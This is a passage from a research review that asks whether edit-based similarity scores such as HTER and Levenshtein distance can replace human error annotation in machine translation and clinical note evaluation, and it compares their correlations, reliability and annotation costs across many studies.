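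They then tested what happens to a competition when human ratings replace HTER as the gold standard. They went back to WMT's 2013 contest for quality estimation, in which 17 programs had predicted the quality of English-to-Spanish translations, and collected at least 15 ratings for each translation. On this data HTER correlated with the ratings at 0.678, better than for most of the nine language pairs. These are the seven programs whose predictions correlated best with the ratings:

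| Program | Correlation with ratings | Rank | Correlation with HTER | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU-ISL-noB | 0.571 | 1 | 0.516 | 5 |
| DCU-SYMC-rc | 0.557 | 2 | 0.595 | 1 |
| CNGL-SVRPLS | 0.553 | 3 | 0.560 | 4 |
| CNGL-SVR | 0.536 | 4 | 0.508 | 6 |
| CMU-ISL-full | 0.532 | 5 | 0.494 | 7 |
| DCU-SYMC-ra | 0.510 | 6 | 0.572 | 3 |
| SHEFMIN-FS | 0.489 | 7 | 0.575 | 2 |

The program that people rated best ranked fifth by HTER, and the program ranked second by HTER came seventh in the human ratings. Graham and colleagues took this as proof that HTER is not a sufficient substitute, even when it correlates fairly well with human ratings.

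That criticism seems right for the top seven programs but too harsh for the rest. The same seven programs lead the rankings by HTER and by human ratings, and the same four come last in the same order. Across all 17 programs, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of about 0.91. Among the top seven it is −0.07, so HTER was practically no help in identifying the best of them.

A correlation of 0.678 easily allows for this, since it means HTER accounts for less than half of the variation in the ratings (0.678² = 0.46). If both kinds of score follow bell curves, HTER will put two drafts in the wrong order about 10 percent of the time when people's ratings of them are two standard deviations apart, 26 percent when they are one apart, and 47 percent when they are a tenth apart, which is hardly better than chance. Averaging over many drafts makes it safer to compare whole systems, unless the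 editing systematically favours one of them.

Programs that predict quality can also match HTER for the wrong reasons. A program might, for instance, have learned which sentences editors tend to rewrite, whether or not the translation is bad. HTER correlates with the ratings at 0.678, so a program that correlates with HTER at 0.516 could in principle correlate with the ratings anywhere between −0.28 and 0.98. For a program at 0.595, the range is −0.19 to 0.99. These ranges overlap almost completely, so it is impossible to tell from the HTER figures alone which program predicts human opinion better.

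### Unedited drafts with low ratings

People gave low ratings to some drafts in the Spanish data that had a perfect HTER of 0. Graham and colleagues examined two of them, each with an average rating of 43 percent.

The first was a translation of "Maybe we're more 'Mexican' than I thought." The Spanish draft was ungrammatical and meant roughly "Perhaps we are more 'from Mexico' than previously thought." The editor should have corrected it but left it unchanged, so the raters were right and the HTER score was wrong.

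The second was "A straightforward man". The draft had *un hombre sencillo* (a simple man), and the reference had *un hombre sincero* (a sincere man). Spanish has no exact equivalent of "straightforward", and Graham and colleagues considered both versions defensible, so the editor was right to accept the draft. The raters gave it a low rating because they had to compare it with the reference, and "simple" does not mean "sincere". The rating method was at fault, and HTER was the better guide here.

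If raters often penalized drafts for departing from the reference, the re-test would make HTER look worse than it is. Graham and colleagues checked this for Russian to English. A bilingual editor corrected each draft from the Russian original, and workers rated the drafts again, this time against the corrections. Very few drafts scored badly against the independent reference but well against the correction. The check covers only one language pair, but it suggests cases like the sincere man are uncommon.

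### When the same people edit and score

In both experiments, different people did the editing and the rating, so part of the gap between HTER and the ratings is disagreement between people. Zouhar, Kloudová and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Optimal Reference Translations*, had the same people do both. They edited and rated four Czech translations of English news, of the kind used as references. Three came from a translation agency, and one of those was post-edited machine output. Two translation scholars wrote the fourth, discussing it until neither could suggest anything better.

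Eleven Czech speakers scored every segment, usually a sentence, from 0 to 6. Four were professional translators, three were translation students and four had no translation training. If a segment did not deserve the top score, they were supposed to edit it until it did.

Annotators gave lower scores to translations they edited more. BLEU between the original and edited versions correlated at 0.66 with the overall score, and other similarity measures did about equally well. This is barely better than the average in the 2016 re-test, even though the instructions tied editing to scoring. When Zouhar and colleagues also used the annotator's identity to predict the score, the correlation rose to 0.76, so the same amount of editing corresponded to different scores depending on the annotator.

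Some annotators lowered a score without editing anything. This happened in at least one scoring category for 5.4 percent of the segments in the scholars' translation. Others made a tiny edit but lowered the score a lot. A professional translator gave 3 out of 6 to a headline about Sony and Disney going back to work on a Spider-Man film, but only deleted the Czech word for "again", which had been correct.

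One sentence was about an Indian agency that oversees the collection of import taxes, but the Czech translation referred to export levies. A professional translator corrected this and much else, and rated the translation 2. Two untrained annotators left the export levies in place and rated the translation 6 and 5. When annotators overlook an error, they edit less and give a higher rating, which strengthens the correlation between similarity and ratings even though both are wrong. The correlation of 0.66 is therefore an optimistic estimate of how well similarity tracks the true quality of a text.

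Agreement between annotators also depended on how good the translation was. Their scores correlated at 0.50 on average for the worst of the four translations and at 0.13 for the best, presumably because the remaining disagreements were mostly about taste. Any measure, including edit counts, will have trouble correlating with human scores on excellent drafts.

### The human standard in 2025 and 2026

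WMT no longer uses edit counts as its standard for human evaluation. In its 2025 competition, human evaluators used error span annotation for most of the language pairs they evaluated, and full MQM annotation for English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

There were too many systems for people to evaluate them all, so the organisers combined five automatic scores to choose which ones the annotators would see. Two scores came from language models acting as judges and three from programs trained to imitate human judgements. None was an edit count. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first by these scores in all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The organisers fell back on plain similarity to an independent reference, measured by shared runs of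 characters and words, only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where nobody had established that the newer measures work.

Even a professional translation is now a doubtful reference for judging a draft. Human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs, so a draft may differ from the reference because it is better. The annotators also agreed only weakly with each other, with correlations of 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.28 for English to Japanese on segments that every annotator scored.

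According to the WMT (2026) task description, the organisers planned to have people evaluate every system in 2026 except obviously broken ones. They adopted a new form of error span annotation that *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz et al., 2026) had tested on English-to-Japanese translations. Annotators see several translations of the same document side by side and score each segment in steps of 5 points. Showing three translations at once instead of one lowered the average disagreement between annotators from 20 points to 17 and made annotation faster.

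Those scores are defined partly by how much editing a translation needs. A translation in the top band, 85 to 100, needs little or no proofreading. One between 45 and 60 is usable only after substantial revision, and one at 20 or below needs complete retranslation. Annotators estimate the amount of correction without making it. They can also give a low score to a sentence that needs only a "not" added, which an edit count would record as a single edit.

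The 2026 contest for automatic evaluation programs also uses these human scores as its gold standard, much as Graham and colleagues recommended ten years earlier. The contest includes a new task, identifying segments with no errors, and the correct answers again come from human annotation (WMT, 2026). Treating an HTER of 0 as the label for an error-free segment would have passed the ungrammatical sentence about being "from Mexico".

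The competition still uses post-edited machine translations as references in 2026, along with versions that programs selected. Unlike HTER, it compares every system's draft with the same edited text. This probably favours the system whose draft the editor started from, and others that translate similarly.

*FACET*, an evaluation program built on a language model, ranked post-edited translations well above human translations written from scratch, with average ranks of 1.3 and 13.3 respectively. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) suggests that post-edited translations may actually be more polished, or that the program may score translations too highly when they stay close to the structure of the original. Deciding between these explanations would require human judgements.

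Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (*In the Blind*, 2026) had seven models translate documents in 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. They used automatic scores to pick a version of each document and tried having GPT-5.5 post-edit it. With their first two prompts, GPT-5.5 rewrote over 99 percent of the documents, and the median similarity to the version it started from was below 0.6. It still changed more than 98 percent of them when strictly instructed to edit as little as possible.

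A low similarity score in this case is evidence of unnecessary editing, since most of the selected translations needed little repair. Using such a model to produce edited versions for HTER would therefore penalize drafts for changes they didn't need. The final references, most of which GPT-5.5 had not edited, also varied in quality. In the human evaluation, they matched the strongest systems for some language pairs and scored as much as 17 points below them for others.

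## A test against clinicians' error annotation

In most of the translation studies, raters gave scores without listing errors. In a study of medical notes, doctors corrected each draft and also listed its errors, so similarity scores can be compared directly with error annotation.

The study grew out of a small pilot, which Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021) reported in *A preliminary study on evaluating Consultation Notes with Post-Editing*. Three doctors listened to recordings of three mock consultations. For each consultation, they each wrote their own note and then edited three others. Two of those came from versions of BART, a language model that predates today's chatbots, and the third came from the doctor who had held the consultation. The three doctors thought a computer had written all the notes they edited. They also counted each note's incorrect statements and its major and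 minor omissions.

The three doctors had very different ideas of a finished note. Across the nine notes, Doctor B counted 38 minor omissions, while Doctors A and C counted 5 each. Doctor B also spent about 30 minutes editing, compared with 11 for Doctor A. For a patient with ear trouble, one doctor's version gave the duration as three weeks and included a latex allergy, while another's gave it as "the last few days" and left out the allergy.

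One doctor became so frustrated with a draft that they pasted in their own note instead of correcting it. A similarity program would treat the pasted note as an edited version of the draft, although it is an independent reference.

Nine notes were too few to calculate correlations. The doctors also found it hard to count errors, partly because the software did not highlight their changes. The main study added tracked changes, which made the errors easier to list but also made the lists depend on the edits.

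### Five doctors and 285 notes

For the main study, Moramarco and colleagues used all 57 mock consultations, each about ten minutes long. They trained ten versions of BART on 130,000 real consultations and deliberately made the versions different, so that the notes would contain a wide range of errors. Each consultation had five notes, four from these models and one from the consulting doctor, and nothing showed which was which. Five general practitioners then worked through all 285 notes:

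1. They listened to the recording and took notes of their own.
2. They edited each of the five notes until it was accurate and relevant, while the software tracked their changes and timed them.
3. They copied each error out of the tracked changes into a list of incorrect statements or a list of omissions, and ticked a box if the error was critical.
4. They commented on any other problems, such as repetition.

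This produced 1,425 edited versions, each with its own list of errors. The annotation is much simpler than MQM, with two error types and one severity level, but it still records individual errors.

### How far the clinicians agreed

Krippendorff's alpha for agreement among the clinicians was 0.541 for the number of incorrect statements and 0.374 for the number of omissions, both well below the usual minimum of 0.667. For omissions, the alphas for pairs of clinicians ranged from −0.024, which is no better than chance, to 0.543.

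Two clinicians can also count the same number of errors but identify different ones. Moramarco and colleagues therefore compared the words that the clinicians had copied out. On a scale where 1 means identical selections, the average overlap was 0.431 for incorrect statements and 0.268 for omissions.

The clinicians found errors even in the doctors' notes, which averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions, compared with 3.9 and 6.6 in the computer-generated notes. The clinician who supervised the study checked two of the doctors' notes. In one, the doctor had written that the patient's wife and children were also vomiting, when the patient had said that only one child had vomited. The supervisor agreed with the evaluators that this was wrong.

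According to the second note, about a cough and cold, the patient could not remember their last check-up for blood pressure or diabetes and did not test their blood sugar at home. Two evaluators listed parts of this as incorrect, a third listed only the abbreviation for diabetes mellitus, and two found no errors. The supervisor also found none, reasoning that the doctor had made normal clinical inferences. But the patient had mentioned a blood test three weeks earlier, so the two who objected arguably had reason to.

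A stricter reader would have found more discrepancies in the doctors' notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had language models check 53 of the same notes against the transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, and 10.7 on average. Many of these may not be errors, because a good note can leave out some of what a patient says. Even so, a program that uses the doctor's note as its reference will sometimes penalize a draft for correct content.

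The number of errors a language model confirms also depends heavily on its instructions. In *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), language models reviewed 1,295 possible errors in notes from three commercial products. The same models, given the same evidence, confirmed 9.3 percent under strict instructions and 79.0 percent under lenient ones.

Much of the disagreement among clinicians seems to be about what belongs in a note. In a study by Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (*Consultation Checklists*, 2022), one clinician listed every fact from a consultation. Three others used this checklist to mark which facts were present in the computer's note and which of the note's statements were correct. Their agreement on individual items, measured by alpha, was 0.739 for the first task and 0.672 for the second, both above the usual minimum. But some of the disagreement had moved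 to what the checklist should include. When two clinicians each made checklists for the same ten consultations, the second clinician's lists covered 94 percent of the first's items, while the first's covered only 78 percent of the second's.

Disagreement among clinicians limits how well any score can match their error counts, but averaging five clinicians' counts, as Moramarco and colleagues did, raises the limit. If a single clinician's counts have a reliability of α, the average of five has a reliability of about 5α/(1 + 4α). The square root of that is the highest correlation to expect even from a perfect measure, about 0.92 for incorrect statements and 0.87 for omissions, so a good score could still correlate strongly with the counts. The calculation assumes that each clinician's mistakes are independent of the score. A score calculated from the same clinicians' edits could exceed the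 limit because it would share their mistakes.

### Why a crude measure did well

Moramarco and colleagues tested 18 automatic metrics, some of them in several variants. They compared each note with three texts: the edited version, the consulting doctor's note, and the notes that the evaluator had taken while listening. These are some of the Spearman correlations with editing time, with signs adjusted so that a higher figure is always better:

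| Measure | Edited version | Consulting doctor's note | Evaluator's own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.780 | 0.547 | 0.453 |
| BERTScore | 0.688 | 0.497 | 0.340 |
| METEOR | 0.667 | 0.415 | 0.203 |
| Word error rate | 0.629 | 0.239 | 0.059 |

Levenshtein distance, the number of character edits, ranked first with all three reference texts. Every measure did best with the edited version, as in translation. The evaluators' own notes were the worst reference, partly because they were lists of key points and often contained more detail than a finished note would.

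The figure of 0.547 may be slightly too high. The consulting doctor's note was also one of the five notes under test, and its distance from itself is zero. If the calculation included those pairs, a fifth of the notes automatically got a perfect score, and those notes also needed less editing than average.

Moramarco and colleagues had expected character-based edit distance to be brittle, since it doesn't measure meaning. They suggest that it did well because editing times and error counts both reflect the work of turning a draft into a correct and relevant note, and the distance measures that work too. This explanation seems right, and it fits their finding that editing time correlated with the total number of errors at 0.829, higher than any of the automatic metrics. But if it is right, the study mostly shows that edit distance measures editing effort, which is a weaker claim than that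 it measures quality.

Levenshtein distance may also have benefited from being a total, as editing times and error counts are. All else being equal, a longer note has a larger Levenshtein distance, takes longer to edit and has more errors. Word error rate also counts edits but divides them by the length of the reference. This removes the effect of length, which may partly explain why word error rate did so much worse.

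### False statements and the length of the note

Moramarco and colleagues also correlated the number of sentences in each note with editing time, and got 0.413. They argued that an automatic metric has to beat this figure to be more useful than counting sentences. Levenshtein distance easily does so for editing time when the reference is the edited version. The same test gives a different answer for false statements:

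| Measure | All errors | Incorrect statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein distance | 0.760 | 0.555 | 0.697 |
| BERTScore | 0.744 | 0.552 | 0.676 |
| METEOR | 0.713 | 0.463 | 0.699 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.613 | 0.745 | 0.375 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.680 | 0.416 | 0.688 |
| Number of sentences | not reported | 0.520 | 0.183 |

For the metrics, this table uses each note's best score against any of the three texts. The best-scoring text would normally be the edited version, but Moramarco and colleagues do not report error-count correlations for the edited version alone. When they averaged the scores for the three texts, Levenshtein distance's correlation with the count of all errors fell to 0.650, and ten other scores did better.

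Levenshtein distance is barely better than sentence count at predicting which notes have more false statements. If the measures roughly follow bell curves, Levenshtein distance will identify which of two randomly chosen notes has more false statements about 69 percent of the time, and sentence count will do so about 68 percent of the time. A hospital could therefore learn almost as much about false statements from the length of a draft, before anyone had edited it. Levenshtein distance is more useful for omissions, where it identifies the right note about 75 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for sentence count.

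Length predicts false statements because every extra sentence is another chance to get something wrong. It is a weak predictor of omissions, since a long note can still leave out something important. Edit distance probably tracks omissions better because clinicians have to type the missing text, often a whole sentence, whereas a false statement may need only one word changed.

ROUGE-L precision did much better for false statements, at 0.745, or about 78 percent of pairs. It is the length of the longest series of words that the draft shares with the reference, divided by the length of the draft. When a clinician deletes or replaces a false statement, fewer of the draft's words remain and the score falls. Adding a missing fact leaves the score unchanged. ROUGE-L recall divides by the length of the reference instead, so added text lowers it. It did much better for omissions than for false statements.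 Edit distance adds both kinds of change together, and the more common omissions probably outweigh the false statements.

This counts in favour of Effort Reduction, the share of a draft's words that a clinician keeps, which has nearly the same formula as ROUGE-L precision. Effort Reduction ignores any text the clinician adds, which makes it a weaker measure of a note's overall quality but may make it better at detecting false statements. The score would still fall if a clinician deleted something true but irrelevant.

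*An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation* (Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2023) tested 21 metrics, not including Levenshtein distance, against errors marked by trained annotators. It divided the error counts by the number of facts or words, which removes most of the effect of length. On 54 notes, the precision of single-word ROUGE had a correlation of 0.73 with the rate of invented facts, compared with 0.39 for its recall. For omissions, the correlation was 0.46 for precision and 0.84 for recall.

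The results were much weaker on their larger collection of 9,222 note sections. No metric had a correlation above 0.47 with either kind of error, and most were between 0.1 and 0.3. Precision even did slightly better than recall for omissions. The reference notes in this collection began as drafts from summarization models, so they were closer to edited versions than ordinary references are. For this collection, the annotators highlighted wrong phrases instead of comparing lists of facts, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. But the large collection gives little reason to expect the strong correlations from small samples to hold elsewhere.

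### Edits and annotations from the same source

In the study by Moramarco and colleagues, the same clinician edited the note and then copied the errors out of the edits, so the similarity score and the error count both depend on what that clinician chose to change. An error the clinician overlooked would be missing from both, and both would make the note look better than it was. If a thorough clinician added details that others would leave out, the similarity score would fall and the number of omissions would rise.

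The counting rules tied the error counts even more closely to the edits. In one training example, the note said "No blood in stool" for a patient who had noticed streaks of blood on wiping. Clinicians were supposed to count this as both an incorrect statement and an omission, because the correction added detail. Changing the duration of diarrhoea from 13 days to 3 counted as only one error. A correction that needed more typing could therefore count as two errors, even if the mistake was no worse.

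The correlation with total errors is 0.760 and not closer to 1, probably in part because some edits did not count as errors. The rules excluded repeated text, grammatical problems and changes of style. Repetition was common, with 93 comments about it, and a clinician who deleted a repeated sentence would increase the edit distance without adding to the error count.

Moramarco and colleagues found that every metric correlated more strongly with total errors than with editing time, using the same combination of the three references. For Levenshtein distance, the correlations were 0.760 and 0.654. The researchers thought editing times contained more noise and more differences of style. The same pattern would appear if the clinicians had copied the errors out of their edits, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

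The lower correlations with the other two texts are also inconclusive. The correlation for Levenshtein distance falls from 0.780 with the edited version to 0.547 with the consulting doctor's note, but comparison with an independently written text also penalizes harmless differences in wording. A clean test would have one group of clinicians edit the notes and another annotate the errors in the unedited drafts.

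The checklist study is a partial test, because its clinicians judged the notes without editing them. Savkov and colleagues scored each note by combining the share of its statements that were correct with the share of checklist facts it contained. Levenshtein distance had a Spearman correlation with this score of 0.003 when the reference was a doctor's note and 0.284 when it was the checklist text. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The corresponding correlations were 0.431 and 0.636 for ROUGE-L, and 0.375 and 0.58 for BERTScore.

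This test used only 20 notes and no edited versions, so it does not refute the earlier result. It does suggest that Levenshtein distance is not an especially good measure of note quality. It no longer outperformed the other metrics when the clinicians' judgements did not come from edits, and when they were shares instead of totals.

### Critical errors

The clinicians ticked "critical" for errors that could lead to medico-legal liability, but the correlations use the plain number of errors, so a missing detail about who the patient lives with counts as much as a missing allergy. The figure of 0.760 therefore does not show whether edit distance can find dangerous notes. Moramarco and colleagues published their annotations, so other researchers could repeat the calculation with critical errors only.

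Such a calculation would also have to account for clinicians' disagreement about severity. In the checklist study, the three clinicians reached an alpha of only 0.522 when they classified statements as critical, non-critical or irrelevant, even though they had the same checklist and had practised together.

Edit distance is worst at tracking unsupported sentences, which are more often serious than omissions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked 450 notes that GPT-4 had written from 25 of the same mock consultations. They judged that 44 percent of the unsupported sentences could affect diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17 percent of the omissions. But omissions were so common that they still made up most of the serious errors, 286 against 84. A measure that finds omissions is therefore useful,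 but a hospital could not rely on it to find unsupported sentences.

### Notes from newer models

GPT-4's notes had about 0.4 unsupported sentences each, while BART's had 3.9 incorrect statements each. GPT-4's notes had 3.8 omissions each, and BART's had 6.6. A large improvement is plausible, although the two studies counted errors differently and Asgari and colleagues have ties to a company that makes such software. GPT-4 is now an old model.

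Commercial products still make errors. In *One note in three*, Fox and colleagues put all 57 mock consultations through three products in the summer of 2026. Of the 228 notes, 99 had at least one confirmed failure, even though the reviewing models were told to reject any finding they could reasonably dispute.

The 2022 correlations are probably higher than they would be for notes like these. Moramarco and colleagues used deliberately varied models, and a wide range of quality can inflate correlations, as Graham and colleagues warned about the 2006 translation experiment. If most drafts contain few or no errors, a larger share of the edits will reflect each doctor's style. Taste similarly seemed to explain most of the disagreement about the best Czech translation.

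## Measurements of time and cost

Nearly all the cost of a similarity score comes from producing the human-edited text that a program compares with the draft. How much the score saves over human error annotation depends on who produces that text and whether they would have done so anyway.

### Edited versions made for an evaluation

Snover and colleagues themselves called HTER expensive. At their rate of 3 to 7 minutes per sentence, one editor would need 50 to 117 hours to prepare 1,000 sentences from a single system. Hurrying the editors may also make the scores less accurate. The editors in the main experiment were new to the task and were told to spend no more than five minutes on a sentence. Their versions lowered the edit rate by a third compared with TER, whereas more experienced editors in pilot studies had lowered it by half. The new editors probably made more changes than the drafts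 needed.

A developer also has to pay for editing again with each new version of a system. Snover and colleagues pointed out that editors can skip sentences whose translations have not changed since the last test. They still considered HTER unsuitable for everyday development and recommended plain TER, which had a correlation of 0.79 with HTER when computed with four independent references.

Professional translators who know both languages work faster. Scarton and colleagues had five of them correct the same 1,047 segments (26,875 words) of machine translation from English to Spanish. Their average times ranged from 2.4 to 4.2 seconds per word. That works out to between 18 and 32 hours per translator for the whole set, with an overall average of about 90 seconds per segment.

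Scarton and colleagues call direct assessment "reasonably cheap" and editing expensive, but give no prices. The ratings they used came from online workers, and the recommended minimum was 15 ratings per segment. Fifteen ratings take more human time than one round of editing, unless a worker can read and rate a translation in 6 seconds. If direct assessment is cheaper, it is presumably because online workers earn less than professional translators.

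### Where the hours went in the clinical study

Each of the five clinicians in the study by Moramarco and colleagues worked for about 30 hours, or 150 hours in total. The paper does not divide these hours between tasks, but its other figures allow a rough calculation:

| Work | Number | Average time | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing computer-generated notes | 1,140 | 136.4 seconds | 43.2 |
| Editing doctors' notes | 285 | 96.5 seconds | 7.6 |
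| Listening to consultations | 285 | about 10 minutes | 47.5 |
| Everything else | | | 51.7 |

Editing took about 51 hours, a third of the total. Dropping the error annotation would have saved only part of the other 99 hours, because clinicians cannot correct a note without knowing what the patient said and would still have had to listen to the recordings. If they played each recording once at normal speed, listening took all but about 52 of those hours. In the remaining time they listed errors, took their own notes and commented on problems such as repetition. Listing the errors therefore took at most about 130 seconds per note, and dropping it would have shortened the study by at most a third.

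Savkov and colleagues give a higher figure for the same study, an hour per consultation. That would be 57 hours per clinician, which does not fit the 30 hours in the original paper. In their own annotation, which used checklists, clinicians reported spending 45 minutes on each consultation: 5 to understand the checklist, 15 on each of two notes, and 10 to listen to the recording and revise their answers. Moramarco and colleagues' clinicians spent only about 6 minutes per note, including the listening. The time saved by dropping annotation therefore depends heavily on how detailed the annotation would have been.

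### When the editing happens anyway

Using similarity saves a lot of time when someone has to correct the draft anyway, as a doctor does before signing a note. But annotation is also quick in that case, because the doctor already knows what happened in the consultation and which parts of the note were wrong. The error surveys in the Davis pilot took physicians a median of 38 seconds. At that rate, surveys on 1,000 notes would take less than 11 hours of physicians' time, while surveys on 100,000 notes would take over 1,000 hours. A hospital that wants to know how often its software makes serious errors could survey doctors about a sample of notes. Similarity is the better choice when the hospital wants a score for every note, provided the score is informative enough to be useful.

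Editors do not necessarily share in the savings. Translation agencies commonly pay less for sentences that resemble ones in their archive of past translations. In *A fuzzier approach to machine translation evaluation*, Parra Escartín and Arcedillo (2015) asked whether the same kind of similarity score could help set fair pay for post-editing. Two translators at their company corrected machine translations of some sentences from a real software manual and translated others from scratch.

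For both translators, the machine's drafts were about 88 percent similar to the final text. One translator was 31 percent faster with the drafts than without them, at 1,728 words an hour compared with 1,319. The other was slightly slower with them, at 910 compared with 933. The faster translator had three years of experience in post-editing and already knew the client's texts, and the slower one had neither advantage. A discount based on similarity would have cut the slower translator's pay even though the drafts had not sped up the work. Two translators are too few to show how common this problem is.

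### Do edit scores measure effort?

Researchers distinguish three kinds of editing effort: the time an editor takes, the technical work of making changes, and the thinking required. HTER counts changes, so it can measure time and thinking only to the extent that they correlate with the number of changes.

Scarton and colleagues tested this by ranking the 1,047 segments by editing time per word and comparing that ranking with rankings by other measures. The middle column below shows the Spearman correlations for the five translators' averaged results. For the last column, they used one translator's edits to predict the average time of the other four, and repeated this for each translator.

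| Measure | Correlation with editing time | Range when predicting the others' time |
|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes per character | 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.60 |
| HTER | 0.69 | 0.45 to 0.62 |
| Direct assessment | 0.52 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| TER, independent reference | 0.30 | not reported |

In the middle column, HTER did clearly better than direct assessment and far better than TER with an independent reference. HBLEU and HMETEOR did about as well as HTER, so for measuring effort, too, using the edited version as the reference mattered more than the choice of formula.

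Much of HTER's lead over direct assessment disappears in the last column, where HTER was ahead for three translators and behind for two, and averaged 0.57 against 0.53 for direct assessment. The original lead came partly from comparing translators' edits with their own times. A translator who rewrites a sentence out of taste makes more edits and takes longer, which strengthens the correlation without making the edits any better at predicting a colleague's work. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to HTER, which relied on a single editor while direct assessment averaged many ratings.

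One translator's editing time predicted the others' time at only 0.58 to 0.63. HTER therefore came close to the best prediction possible from one person's work, and most of the remaining error probably reflects real differences between translators.

Critics had argued that HTER agrees too poorly with ratings of meaning to serve as a gold standard. Scarton and colleagues reply that the right measure depends on the purpose. A manager deciding which segments to give to experienced translators needs a forecast of editing time, and ratings of meaning are a weaker measure for that purpose. This is a good defence of HTER as a measure of effort for planning translation work, but it does not support using HTER in place of error annotation.

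Other studies found a weaker link even with editing effort. In *Challenges in Predicting Machine Translation Utility for Human Post-Editors*, Denkowski and Lavie had seven translation students correct 180 machine translations of software documentation. Editing time did not appear to correlate with HTER, even after adjusting for the students' different speeds. But they timed whole documents rather than sentences, and there were only five documents, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

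The systems in both studies predate neural machine translation or its widespread use. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) had professional translators edit Czech drafts from 13 neural systems. Drafts from systems with higher BLEU scores needed fewer edits, but not clearly less time. The weakest system's drafts were the least similar to their edited versions, at 0.65 on a measure of shared character runs, and took 5.1 seconds per word to edit. Drafts from a system that translated whole documents at once scored 0.80 but took 8.0 seconds per word, longer than the 6.0 seconds per word for translating from scratch.

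Across the 13 systems, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.19 between similarity and time. Contrary to expectation, drafts that needed fewer changes took slightly longer, but with so few systems this is indistinguishable from no relation. Each system's eight documents went to eight different editors, so one or two slow editors could distort a system's average and hide a real relation. Zouhar and colleagues also had to guess which pauses were breaks. They counted at most 10 seconds of thinking time per word, and warn that this choice affects the results considerably.

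In the study, editors spent 3.2 seconds per word on human translations, more than half the time they needed to translate from scratch, although they changed little. Moramarco and colleagues' clinicians similarly took over a minute and a half to read and edit each of the doctors' own notes. Checking a text can therefore take a good deal of work even when the editor changes nothing.

### Moved and pasted text

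Editors do not type all their corrections. They also move paragraphs and paste in text from other documents, which can change hundreds of characters in a few seconds. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, propose a measure that counts such changes as small. It uses a method from file compression that saves space by replacing repeated text with a pointer to where it occurred before:

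1. The program reads the draft from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is the longest run of characters that has already occurred, or a single character if that character is new.
2. It does the same with a longer text, consisting of the draft, a separator and the edited version.
3. It subtracts the first number of pieces from the second.

Suppose the draft is "abcdefgh" and the editor swaps its halves to get "efghabcd". The draft has eight pieces because all eight letters are new. The longer text has eleven: those eight, the separator, "efgh" and "abcd". The distance is 3, and it would still be about 3 if each half were a long paragraph. The Levenshtein distance is 8 for the letters and would be in the hundreds for the paragraphs.

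Devatine and Abraham tested the compression distance on 200 accounting questions in French. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered them without access to an expert's answer. Four accountants then corrected every answer while consulting the expert's text. The Pearson correlation with editing time was 0.71 for the compression distance and 0.68 for Levenshtein distance. Devatine and Abraham then attached the expert's text to the draft before measuring, so that a passage pasted from it would count as a repetition. This raised the correlation to 0.81 for the compression distance and lowered it to 0.59 for Levenshtein distance.

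The gap between 0.81 and 0.59 exaggerates the advantage because, with the expert's text attached, Levenshtein distance counts every unused part of that text as a deletion that nobody made. Comparing each measure at its best, 0.81 against 0.68, is fairer. The gain is still worthwhile, but a program can only achieve it if it knows which texts the editor might have pasted from.

On the translations from Scarton and colleagues, the two distances did about equally well, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.73 for the five translators. Devatine and Abraham suggest this is because the editing software did not directly support moving blocks of text.

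TER did much worse on these translations, at 0.26 to 0.38, although HTER, calculated from the same edited versions, had correlated at 0.58 to 0.71 with the individual translators' times. The main reason is probably sentence length. Scarton and colleagues used time per word, whereas Devatine and Abraham used total time, which is longer for long sentences. The two distances are also totals that increase with sentence length, which raises their correlation with total time, as it probably did for Levenshtein distance in the clinical study. TER does not have this advantage. The studies also used different kinds of correlation. Devatine and Abraham do not report how well length alone correlates with total time.

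### Which corrections take long

If some corrections take longer than others, an edit count might predict time better when it includes the type of edit. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) collected data to test this for programs that correct grammar. Professional editors corrected 5,789 English sentences, both in their original form and after each of two such programs had corrected them. The editors spent an average of 31.2 seconds on each original sentence, compared with 26.8 and 27.5 seconds on the two programs' outputs.

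They then trained models to predict editing time from sentence length and the number and types of edits. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.565 with the actual times and were typically off by at least 16 seconds. A simpler model that distinguished only insertions, deletions and replacements, plus whether the sentence needed any correction, reached 0.559. More detailed edit types, such as verb or comma edits, therefore barely improved the predictions.

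Vadehra and colleagues nevertheless report that paraphrasing had the largest effect on time, followed by punctuation. The paraphrasing result is plausible, because an editor has to think of a new wording. The punctuation result is harder to interpret, because their figures give the change in predicted time for a typical variation in the number of edits. An edit type can therefore rank highly because its count varies widely, even if each edit is quick.

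Zaretskaya, Vela and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Post-editing Time and Effort for Different Types of Machine Translation Errors*, started from errors that professionals had already annotated with MQM. They selected 200 German machine translations that each contained a single error, put braces around it, and asked 19 translation students to correct only that part. These are the results for some of the more common types:

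| Error type | Sentences | Average seconds | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overly literal translation | 18 | 57.6 | 0.43 |
| Name of a company, product or similar | 6 | 55.6 | 0.30 |
| Mistranslation | 41 | 46.8 | 0.26 |
| Word order | 9 | 37.0 | 0.16 |
| Omission | 12 | 33.0 | 0.17 |
| Word form | 34 | 32.8 | 0.18 |
| Typography | 7 | 27.1 | 0.36 |

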